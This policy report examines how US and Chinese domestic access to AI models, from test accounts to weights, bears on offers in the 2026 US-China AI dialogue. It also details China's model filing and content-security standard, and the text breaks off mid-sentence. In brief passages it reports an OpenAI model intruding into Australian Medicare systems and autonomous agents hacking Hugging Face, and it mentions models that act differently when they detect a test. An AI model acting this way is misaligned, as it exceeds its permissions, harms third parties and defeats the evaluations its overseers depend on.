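# Chinese and American government access to AI models at home, and what it predicts about international offers

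## The two governments, their AI developers and the talks between them

Companies in the United States and China make the world's most capable AI models, and each government has its own way of examining its companies' models. China requires developers of public AI services to file their models and pass a security assessment, while the United States tests models from its leading companies under voluntary agreements. A government's domestic access is what it can obtain from developers under its jurisdiction. This may include documents, answers to test questions, use of a model, or the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The question of whether either government might one day examine the other's models was fairly academic until 2026, when the two set up a dialogue about the risks of AI.

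### Why one state would examine another's models

A model from one country can do damage in another, sometimes without anyone intending it. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. The following month, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Australia is an American ally. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack, and having already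 tested the model would have given them some evidence to help them judge.

Another reason is to check that promises are kept. If the two governments agreed, for example, not to permit the release of a model able to attack power grids, each would want proof that the other was complying, and a developer's own report would hardly be enough. Washington and Beijing are far from such an agreement.

Talks are also a way to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, who defended talks with China as "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chu argued that a country that stays away gives up the chance to understand the other side's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. She was speaking of conversations between officials. Access to the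 models themselves would serve the same purpose far better, because an examiner who looks for dangers in a model will also find its weaknesses, and the officials on the other side know this.

### Three depths of access

How much an examiner learns about a model, such as whether it could help someone break into a power company's network, depends on how much access the developer gives them.

With *black-box access*, the examiner sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a paying customer does. If the examiner words a request in several hundred ways and the model refuses nearly all of them, the result shows how the product behaves but not whether the model can do what was asked.

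*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, or a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The examiner sends the same requests to the version without safeguards, which writes working attack code. The examiner now knows that the model can write such code and that only its safeguards stop it from doing so for the public.

*White-box access* means full access to a model's weights and internals. The examiner can run the model, retrain it and trace what happens inside it as it answers. This matters most when a model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, speaking at a Brookings Institution event in October, named systems that behave differently when they detect a test as a fit subject for technical exchange between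 the two countries. An examiner with white-box access can look for an internal signal that accompanies this detection, suppress it, and see whether the model still refuses to write the attack code. But anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model, so handing them to a foreign examiner comes close to giving the model away, unless the examination happens on machines that the owner controls.

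Even black-box access is useful to a competitor. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one's own model on the output of another company's model. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Beijing called the accusation groundless, Lim and Kok report. Distillation requires only questions and answers, so a government that asked to put a few hundred thousand test questions to a rival's best model would meet some suspicion, even if its reasons were good.

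### The developers and the agencies that deal with them

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chow writes that Anthropic's Mythos model, which came out in April 2026 and showed a new level of skill at cyberattacks, raised concern about AI in both capitals. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. All three are among the six firms in the September accusation. China Daily, a state newspaper, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in early October, down from about 9 percent in May.

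Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so an American examiner can download one and have white-box access to it without asking permission. Customers can use the leading American models only through an interface, without access to the weights. An American official who wanted to see more of Chinese AI would therefore mostly be asking about unreleased models or how developers trained their models, while a Chinese official would be asking for the internals of nearly every frontier American model.

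China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the compulsory filing of models and the accompanying security assessment. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) oversees the software and telecoms industries and helps set their technical standards.

The US Commerce Department both houses the government's AI testing centre and administers export controls on commercial technology, which require government permission to pass a technology to foreigners. The testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026; this report uses "the US institute" for all three. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, was one of the three agencies behind the distillation accusation. Testing remains voluntary, though Executive Order 14409 singles out "covered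 frontier models", whose cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials had met about AI once, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, before President Trump and President Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026. Accounts of what the two leaders settled there differ slightly. Chow writes that the countries agreed to a new round of talks after the summit, with few details. Lim and Kok write that the idea of a dialogue came up but the leaders did not formalise it. Stan (2026) writes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that neither side signed anything. Trump and Xi probably agreed to talks in principle and went no further.

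On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The negotiators were therefore trade and finance officials. To promise access to a model, they would have to get it from the CAC, the US institute or the developers.

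Xi's state visit to Washington followed, from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own statement of the result. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. They contain the same two commitments:

- a dialogue in which the two countries exchange views on the risks and benefits of the technology;
- a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

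The two texts, though short, differ in places. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two leaders had agreed on the term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

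The incident channel is the more concrete of the two commitments, but in mid-November EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, sees its modesty as a strength because the two governments can use it without trusting each other, as long as they accept that they share vulnerabilities. The history of such lines is discouraging. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore doubted whether the governments would use the new mechanism well, and Lim and Kok add that it leaves out the private sector. That looks like a serious gap, since the developer will usually be the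 first to know that something has gone wrong.

Both sides previewed agendas for November that only partly overlapped. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the dialogue does not list that item. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster, gave a fuller Chinese view in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"). It wanted a common scale for grading risks, so that both governments would mean the same thing by a "major risk" or a model out of control. It also wanted rules on which incidents governments must report, how fast, with what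 information, and what consequences they would face for staying silent. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September and that the specifics would wait for November.

It is unclear whether officials held that November exchange as a separate session. On 17 November it still had no separate date. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the dialogue should take up next. In the photo caption, the next round was still set for November. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that Caixin's editors knew of no result.

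Trump and Xi met for a third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he spoke out against strong regulation of AI. Bessent was more specific. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both accounts of the Shenzhen meeting come from the American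 side, and neither is a text that one government could hold the other to. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither the September passages on AI nor these accounts of Shenzhen mention access to models. Bessent's item on testing concerns methods, and a laboratory can explain how it checks a model for hacking skills without giving visitors access to it. Yuyuan Tantian's reporting rules come somewhat closer to access, because a useful warning about a runaway model might have to include facts about the model itself. American specialists at the Brookings event in October had even smaller steps in mind. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because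 the data needed for such negotiations do not exist.

Still, the discussion is moving towards the period before release, when access would matter. Bessent wants to compare how the two countries test models before release, and Abiri proposes that the next topic be what developers must do before release. At that point, usually only the developer and perhaps its own government can see a model. If the dialogue got that far, one government might offer to let the other, or a body acting for both, examine models made under its jurisdiction. Or it might ask for the same access to its rival's models. Each would have to judge whether the other could deliver what it promised and was serious about what it asked for. The nearest available evidence is how each government treats its own developers. The question is whether a rival can infer from a government's access to models at home what that government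 could offer or ask for.

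## The argument from domestic access to international offers

That inference depends on what "access" means, because the word covers three separate powers. A government may be able to see a model at any of the three depths, stop its release, or share what it has seen with a foreign state.

### Seeing, stopping and sharing

A government can hold any one of these powers without the other two. Suppose a developer invites its country's science ministry to test a new model for two weeks before launch, under a contract that keeps the results confidential. The testers find that the model can write code to disable the pumps at a waterworks, and they urge the company to wait, but it launches on schedule. The ministry could examine the model, but it could not stop the launch, and it cannot warn the country next door without breaking the contract.

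In another country, a minister can order any online service to close for ninety days, but no law requires companies to let officials examine their models. When newspapers report an accident involving an AI service, the minister closes it. Neighbouring governments ask what went wrong, but the minister knows only what the newspapers reported. Even if an engineer explained the cause, a trade secrets law would forbid the minister to share it.

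A treaty could allow two countries' agencies to exchange anything they learn about dangerous software, including trade secrets. But if developers owed the agencies nothing and could release what they liked, the agencies might still have had nothing to send after five years.

One power can help a government acquire another, because a company that needs permission to launch a model will seldom refuse to let officials inspect it, whatever the law says about inspection. Sharing with a foreign government can range from telling it that a model failed a test to letting its examiners run the tests themselves. The latter is a much larger step, and it is the one that matters for the rest of the argument.

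### The four premises

An offer to open models to a rival is credible if the other side has reason to think that the government will carry it out. A demand to examine the rival's models is credible if the other side has reason to take it seriously. The argument that domestic access predicts both runs as follows:

1. A government cannot deliver access that it cannot obtain.
2. It may pass on the access that it does obtain.
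3. What it imposes at home shows what it can tolerate from abroad.
4. The rival can observe all this.

Therefore domestic access sets the range of offers that a government can credibly make and of demands that it can fairly make.

A government that can query its companies' models but has no right to their weights cannot credibly promise a rival the weights, by the first premise, but it can promise black-box tests, by the second. By the third, it can also fairly ask for black-box tests of the rival's models, because its own developers already tolerate them and it would presumably accept the same request in return. The rival knows this, so it will doubt a promise of weights and resent a demand for its own.

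The first two premises therefore support the conclusion about offers and the third supports the conclusion about demands. Both conclusions need the fourth.

The first premise sets only an upper limit on what a government can offer. A government might have every model in the country on its own computers and still have nothing to offer if its laws or security services kept foreigners out. Predicting an offer therefore also requires the second premise, which concerns law and permission and has to be checked country by country. The limit does not apply when a developer gives foreign examiners access to its model directly, as Chinese companies do for everyone when they publish weights. The government then only has to avoid interfering.

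### Promises that need consent at home

A well-known theory supports the first premise. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with foreigners and with people at home, and both must accept any deal. The people at home may be legislators, agencies, interest groups or anyone else whose consent the deal needs to take effect. Putnam calls this consent ratification, whether or not anybody votes. For example, ratification fails if an indebted government promises the International Monetary Fund austerity but trade unions withhold the cooperation that austerity requires. Similarly, while testing is voluntary, a developer could defeat an American promise to open a model by declining to take part.

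The *win-set* is the set of agreements that would gain this consent in a yes-or-no decision. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. But a negotiator with a small win-set may get a better deal.

Suppose two governments are bargaining over how many days a year one side's examiners may test the other's models. The examiners' legislature will not approve fewer than 20 days, and the host country's developers will not accept more than 60, so any number from 20 to 60 is possible. If the developers persuade their own legislature to cap foreign testing at 30 days, the agreement has to fall between 20 and 30, and the host benefits from the limit on what it can concede. A cap of 10 days would prevent any agreement, because the examiners' legislature requires at least 20.

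So a government with little power over its developers can have an advantage in negotiations, because its negotiators can say that they would like to agree but the companies would never accept it. Putnam adds that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less credible when they plead domestic pressure. The Chinese government already compels developers to submit their models, so a Chinese official would have some trouble blaming a refusal on the developers, but could still blame the security services.

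The drawback of a small win-set is that other governments doubt one's promises. Putnam distinguishes *voluntary defection*, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from *involuntary defection*, in which it cannot deliver because ratification fails. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. In the mid-1980s, German officials feared that the Reagan administration would be unable to keep any promise to cut the budget deficit, even one made in good faith. The separation of powers makes involuntary defection more likely in the United States and, in Putnam's view, makes potential partners more wary. A government that promises other countries access to AI models risks involuntary defection if it cannot obtain that access.

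Putnam's main case, however, also shows that the first premise is too rigid. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980, a step Congress had been blocking for years. Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the bargain first. In April 1979 Carter decided to lift the controls gradually by administrative action, so that American prices would reach world levels by October 1981. Putnam thinks Carter very probably would not have done this without the summit, at least on that scale and timetable. Some of Carter's officials had wanted the policy all along, and American negotiators had at times invited foreigners to press them harder on oil imports.

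An international promise can therefore create a domestic power that did not exist when the government made it. The premise should be about what a government could obtain once it had a deal, which is much harder to infer from the present rules. It is unclear whether the Bonn pattern would carry over to AI. American officials who want compulsory testing could cite a Chinese offer that depended on it, but their opponents would use the same offer to call compulsory testing a Chinese idea.

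The record from Bonn also weakens the fourth premise. Putnam reports that the negotiators there were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, even though their countries were allies with free newspapers. Most American officials did not realise that the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the economic stimulus he publicly resisted. A government that does read its rival correctly also has reason to hide it, since it may get a more generous offer by pretending to doubt that the other side can deliver.

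### Signs that a government means it

A government that is able to keep a promise may not intend to. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal by which leaders try to convince foreigners of their intentions. They can *tie their hands*, which means acting so that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through. For example, a president could announce on television that Chinese examiners will visit an American laboratory by June, and would then have to explain the failure if nobody came. Or they can *sink costs*, which means paying up front, as a government does when it mobilises troops. A government could do this here by building a secure testing site for foreign examiners before any had agreed to come. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

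Domestic access is a poor signal of either kind. A signal is informative about a government's intentions only if a government without those intentions would be less likely to send it. A government that sets up an agency to test its own companies' models has spent money, but it would have spent the same amount even if it never intended to give foreigners access. A rival who studies the agency therefore learns something about the government's capabilities but very little about its intentions.

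An international testing body might give better evidence. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to such bodies, which may influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. A rival would learn more from a government's decision to join one than from any amount of testing at home, because a government that wanted no foreign examiners would have little reason to join.

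Political scientists disagree about which kind of government makes more believable promises. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, starts by observing that leaders under different institutions differ in their ability to commit to future action. Much of the literature gives democracies the advantage, because voters and legislators can punish a leader who breaks a promise. Martin had argued in an earlier book that a legislature's involvement makes a promise more credible, partly because objections come out before the government commits itself. Putnam's account of Congress is slightly at odds with this view, because a legislature that can bind a president to a deal can also stop him from carrying it out.

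The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that in many autocracies, members of the ruling elite can remove a leader who backs down in front of foreigners, which gives his public commitments some weight. Her argument challenges the case against autocracies, which rests on the idea that their leaders answer to no one. The threat of removal is much weaker where the leader controls the elite's careers and the security services. If she is right, the value of a Chinese promise would depend on whether Xi's colleagues could still punish him for breaking it, which is very hard to observe from Washington.

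A rival also has to find out whether a government is keeping its word after the deal. Cowhey (1993) compares the United States and Japan in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, and argues that domestic politics affects how well other countries can do this. An American developer that objected to foreign testers might sue or complain to a newspaper, and Beijing would hear about it. Washington could hardly count on learning of a Chinese developer's objections in the same way.

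Firm commitments at home may not help a government cooperate abroad. Conconi and Perroni's *Do Credible Domestic Institutions Promote Credible International Agreements?* models governments whose promises to their own people and to each other must be self-sustaining. It finds that efficient policies may be easiest to sustain when governments cannot commit in advance at home. A lack of domestic commitment is more likely to help when domestic policies have large effects in other countries, as AI policy surely does if a company's model can accidentally break into a foreign health service. The result comes from an abstract model and doesn't justify leaving AI unregulated, but it does mean that one cannot assume the government with firmer rules at home will be the better partner.

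### What inspectors learn besides what they came for

The third premise, that a government can tolerate from foreigners what it imposes at home, has the least support in theory. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, despite how much both sides would save, partly because inspections reveal too much. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles also finds out how to attack the base.

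Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each round the first state can invest in a banned weapon at a cost *k*. The effort succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to the state than its position if the other side catches and punishes it. When the effort has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability *τ*. A deal spares both sides the expense of arming and conflict, and this saving, *S*, is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state will not cheat in secret if

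[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapon becomes known or because monitoring exposes the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The right side is then 7, so monitoring has to catch at least 62.5 percent of attempts. If the weapon were more valuable, with *G* at 50, that minimum would rise to 87.5 percent.

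Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum. Beyond that level of openness, the monitoring state learns so much of military value that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the deal. If the maximum were 50 percent in the first example, no amount of inspection would satisfy both requirements, and the two states would go without an agreement that could have made both better off.

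They find this trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany would stay militarily weaker. The powers had the most success with limits on large warships, which spies could verify without permission. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

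AI models look like a bad case for inspection. The same weights hold a model's dangerous skills and its commercial value, and a tester who finds out whether a model can attack a power grid also learns how useful it would be to its owner's armed forces. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder than warships to limit without inspections, since warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma in which states may want to restrain a technology's military uses but not its valuable civilian ones.

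None of this arises when a government examines its own country's models. Anything its testers learn incidentally stays with the government that has the most reason to protect it, whereas the same knowledge would be a threat in a rival's hands. A government can therefore require its developers to hand over their weights and refuse foreigners even a black-box test without being inconsistent. Its practice at home shows how much scrutiny its developers can tolerate, but is little guide to how much the state can tolerate from an adversary.

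Greater access at home might even go with less ability to offer access abroad. Coe and Vaynman compare two hypothetical states. One has a free press, and civilian firms with no security role own the sites to be inspected. The other has a government that hides much of the country's affairs, and its military runs the sites. Inspection is riskier for the secretive state, because inspectors might discover corruption, economic weakness or dissent in the army. If governments that strictly control developers also tend to be secretive in this way, those with the most access at home could be the least able to offer any to a rival. China resembles the secretive state only in part, since its leading developers are commercial companies and many of their best models are already public.

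A government's willingness to open up can also change. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. If so, an election or a purge could change which offers are credible even if the rules on testing stayed the same.

### Certifying the regulator instead of the model

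*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to their national regulators. Domestic regulation would then serve an international purpose without anyone having to show a model to a rival. This would be the fullest diplomatic use of domestic access, because the organisation would examine the access itself.

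The scheme starts with a group of states that agree on minimum standards. Each state writes the standards into its law, and its regulator licenses and inspects the developers. The organisation assesses whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it. Member states refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The organisation could make these trade bans a condition of certification. A state that failed to apply the bans to an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, so enforcement would not depend on governments deciding to act together each time. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin.

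Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and airports, monitors states through an online system, and checks whether governments have fixed the faults it found. If the American aviation regulator concludes that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues point out that China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same minimum standards. Both governments thus accept that a foreign aviation regulator's work can be good enough to rely on.

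Another precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses whether countries' controls on money laundering achieve eleven defined outcomes. It cannot legally force a country to change its policies, but it publishes a "gray list" and a blacklist of countries with serious failings. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) describe how these lists make non-compliance costly.

This arrangement appeals to rivals because it hardly depends on the second premise. The national regulator sees the models and can stop them, while other states receive only evidence about the regulator. Trager and colleagues expect this to ease the fears of states with leading laboratories, which might suspect an international inspector of collecting trade secrets. Some states are thought to have used nuclear inspections for that purpose.

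The main objection is that the certified regulator answers to the very government that the rival distrusts. A visiting auditor can confirm that an agency has legal powers, qualified staff and orderly files, but not whether it would report a dangerous model that its government wanted to keep quiet. In aviation, a lax regulator's failures eventually lead to crashes, which are hard to hide. A state could keep a dangerous model secret for years, especially since the proposal excludes anything built under the state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.

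Trager and colleagues defend this exclusion by arguing that private companies build most of the leading models. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested an estimated $3 billion. They add that arms control is slow and that civilian rules could serve as a trial for military ones. This is a fair answer if the worry is an accident at a company, but not much help if the worry is a government that means to deceive.

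The scheme also needs domestic regulators with real powers. In 2023 Trager and colleagues thought it likely that licensing, or something close to it, would emerge in the leading states over the following years. In 2026, the United States tests frontier models under voluntary agreements rather than the licences the scheme calls for. China at least has a compulsory procedure that an auditor could assess.

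## China's compulsory filing and security assessment

Chinese officials test a chatbot before the public can use it, and make the developer wait until they are satisfied. The written rules describe the procedure only as a registration, much like the one China already had for the algorithms that pick the next video in an app. A foreign government that relied on Chinese oversight would have to consider that officials can tighten or relax this practice without a change in the law.

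### What the rules require

The older duty, algorithm filing, dates from March 2022, when China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that people could use to spread political views or organise. Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must register details including its name, the type of algorithm and its own assessment of the algorithm. It must also carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions". In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, infers from the filing deadline that the drafters intended a simple registration after launch rather than a licence before it.

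The late 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", which largely overlaps with generative AI, repeated both duties. They distinguish companies that offer a service from companies that supply the technology behind it, so one model may have to be filed twice. Baidu, the search company, filed its Ernie model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products.

The main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it for its own research without filing anything. This exemption was added late in the drafting. Teng (2023) reported that the final text was much narrower in scope than the draft, and quoted Jeremy Daum of the China Law Translate blog, who thought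 the change might mean that Beijing believed there was an AI race and wanted to stay competitive.

Article 17 requires a provider whose service has the same public-opinion or mobilisation features to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and to file its algorithm under the 2022 rules. It does not require the government to do the assessment, or the provider to wait for approval. In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, describes the requirement as a duty to complete a government assessment before the service opens to the public. That is a fair account of what happens to most chatbots, but it goes beyond the wording of Article 17.

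Under Article 19, when the authorities inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works. It must also give "necessary" technical and data support. An official might interpret this support broadly enough to include the model's weights, but Bit Wise's account of how the CAC examines models mentions only documents and test accounts.

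According to Lawfare, providers that skip registration or whose models fail it face fines, suspension or removal from app stores under the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026.

### What companies go through

The CAC now runs two filing processes. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through them. Algorithm filing turned out to be fairly easy and largely a formality. Regulators created the generative model filing for public generative AI after the Interim Measures. It is much harder, and the CAC has never publicly explained how it works. One of the lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

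A company usually completes the algorithm filing first. If its product is open to the public, it must then complete a more demanding filing, though the lawyers disagreed about whether the company applies for it or waits for the CAC to ask. For this second filing, the company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so the provincial cyberspace office can test the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, until they are satisfied.

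A test account gives officials black-box access. They can learn a good deal from the documents about how the developer prepared the data and what it blocks, but the developer supplies those documents. L-Squared, an anonymous tech worker in Beijing, has argued that companies can train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators.

It is less clear who does the testing. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced it to other agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify. Some sources described provincial offices running their own tests, while others said these offices only pass the paperwork to Beijing. Practice may vary by province. Everyone agreed that the testers care most about content, above all political content.

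No published rule sets the length of a test or the number of rounds. Baidu released its Ernie chatbot to the public 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, so the wait can be short, at least for a large company that had probably been talking to officials beforehand. Other companies may spend a long time revising and retesting their models. Outright failure is hardly possible, because a company that does not pass can change its model and try again. The government publishes only the successes. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since universities and research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to put them online.

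Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, writes that many companies now only have to register their assessments with the local CAC office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The lawyers' descriptions of test accounts and repeated rounds fit Sheehan's view better, at least for public chatbots in 2024. The CAC also continues its oversight after launch, staying in contact with providers much as it does with social media platforms.

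A company that builds on another company's filed model generally does not have to repeat the full filing. For example, a travel agency whose booking assistant calls a filed model through its API generally registers the assistant with the local cyberspace office instead. Officials then rely on the earlier tests of the underlying model, so they learn little new about the model from the registration.

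By August 2024, 190 models had completed the generative model filing. Hogue-Spears counts 346 services by April 2025, so the CAC was accepting about 20 a month. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* examines more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, but these come from several datasets within the registry system, so they are not a count of models that officials have tested. The CAC may have struggled to process even 20 filings a month. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it could not keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to make filing large models simpler and cheaper for companies.

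### The national standard

Developers prepare for the filing and security assessment using a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation in 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and MiniMax helped to draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which is not binding by itself. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, so developers that want officials to accept their filings have good reason to follow it.

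An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or health;
- five commercial violations, including breaches of intellectual property and trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy;
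- two risks for sensitive uses such as medicine and finance, namely inaccurate content and content that is no help to the user.

Much of the standard concerns training data, on the reasoning that a model will not produce content that was not in its training data. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a sample, and must not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer later filters everything it has collected. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 items by hand, of which at least 96 percent must be clean, and uses software to check at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 percent must be clean.

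The finished model faces three tests.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering the first 17 risks | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
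| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on topics such as China's political system, history and culture | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The last test is there because a developer could otherwise pass the second with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The 90 percent pass mark in the first test applies to what the model writes before any filtering in the finished product, which may be why the mark is fairly low.

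Developers write the test questions and must update them at least once a month. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, says that developers run all the tests themselves or pay an agency of their choice, and that hardly anyone had used an agency. The draft did not require developers to try to trick the model into breaking its rules, and the tests in the final standard are also plain questions and answers. The authorities also run their own tests, which may be stricter. NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and showing a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, because provincial offices often ask for more than the standard requires.

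The minimums also allow a model to pass both tests while failing every question on one risk. The standard requires at least 50 questions in the main bank on each political or discrimination risk, and 20 on each of the others. If a developer has exactly 2,000 questions, 50 of them on the promotion of terrorism or extremism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. The model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5 percent if it got the rest right. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. It requires at least 20 questions per risk out of 500, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12 on terrorism, and a model that answered all 12 but refused everything else would have a refusal rate of 96 percent. This is a good reason to give officials a test account, since they would probably notice the problem after a few questions.

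### What a score of 90 percent means

Suppose that a model gives acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 sampled questions. A different sample would have produced a slightly different score, and the usual 95 percent margin of error for this is

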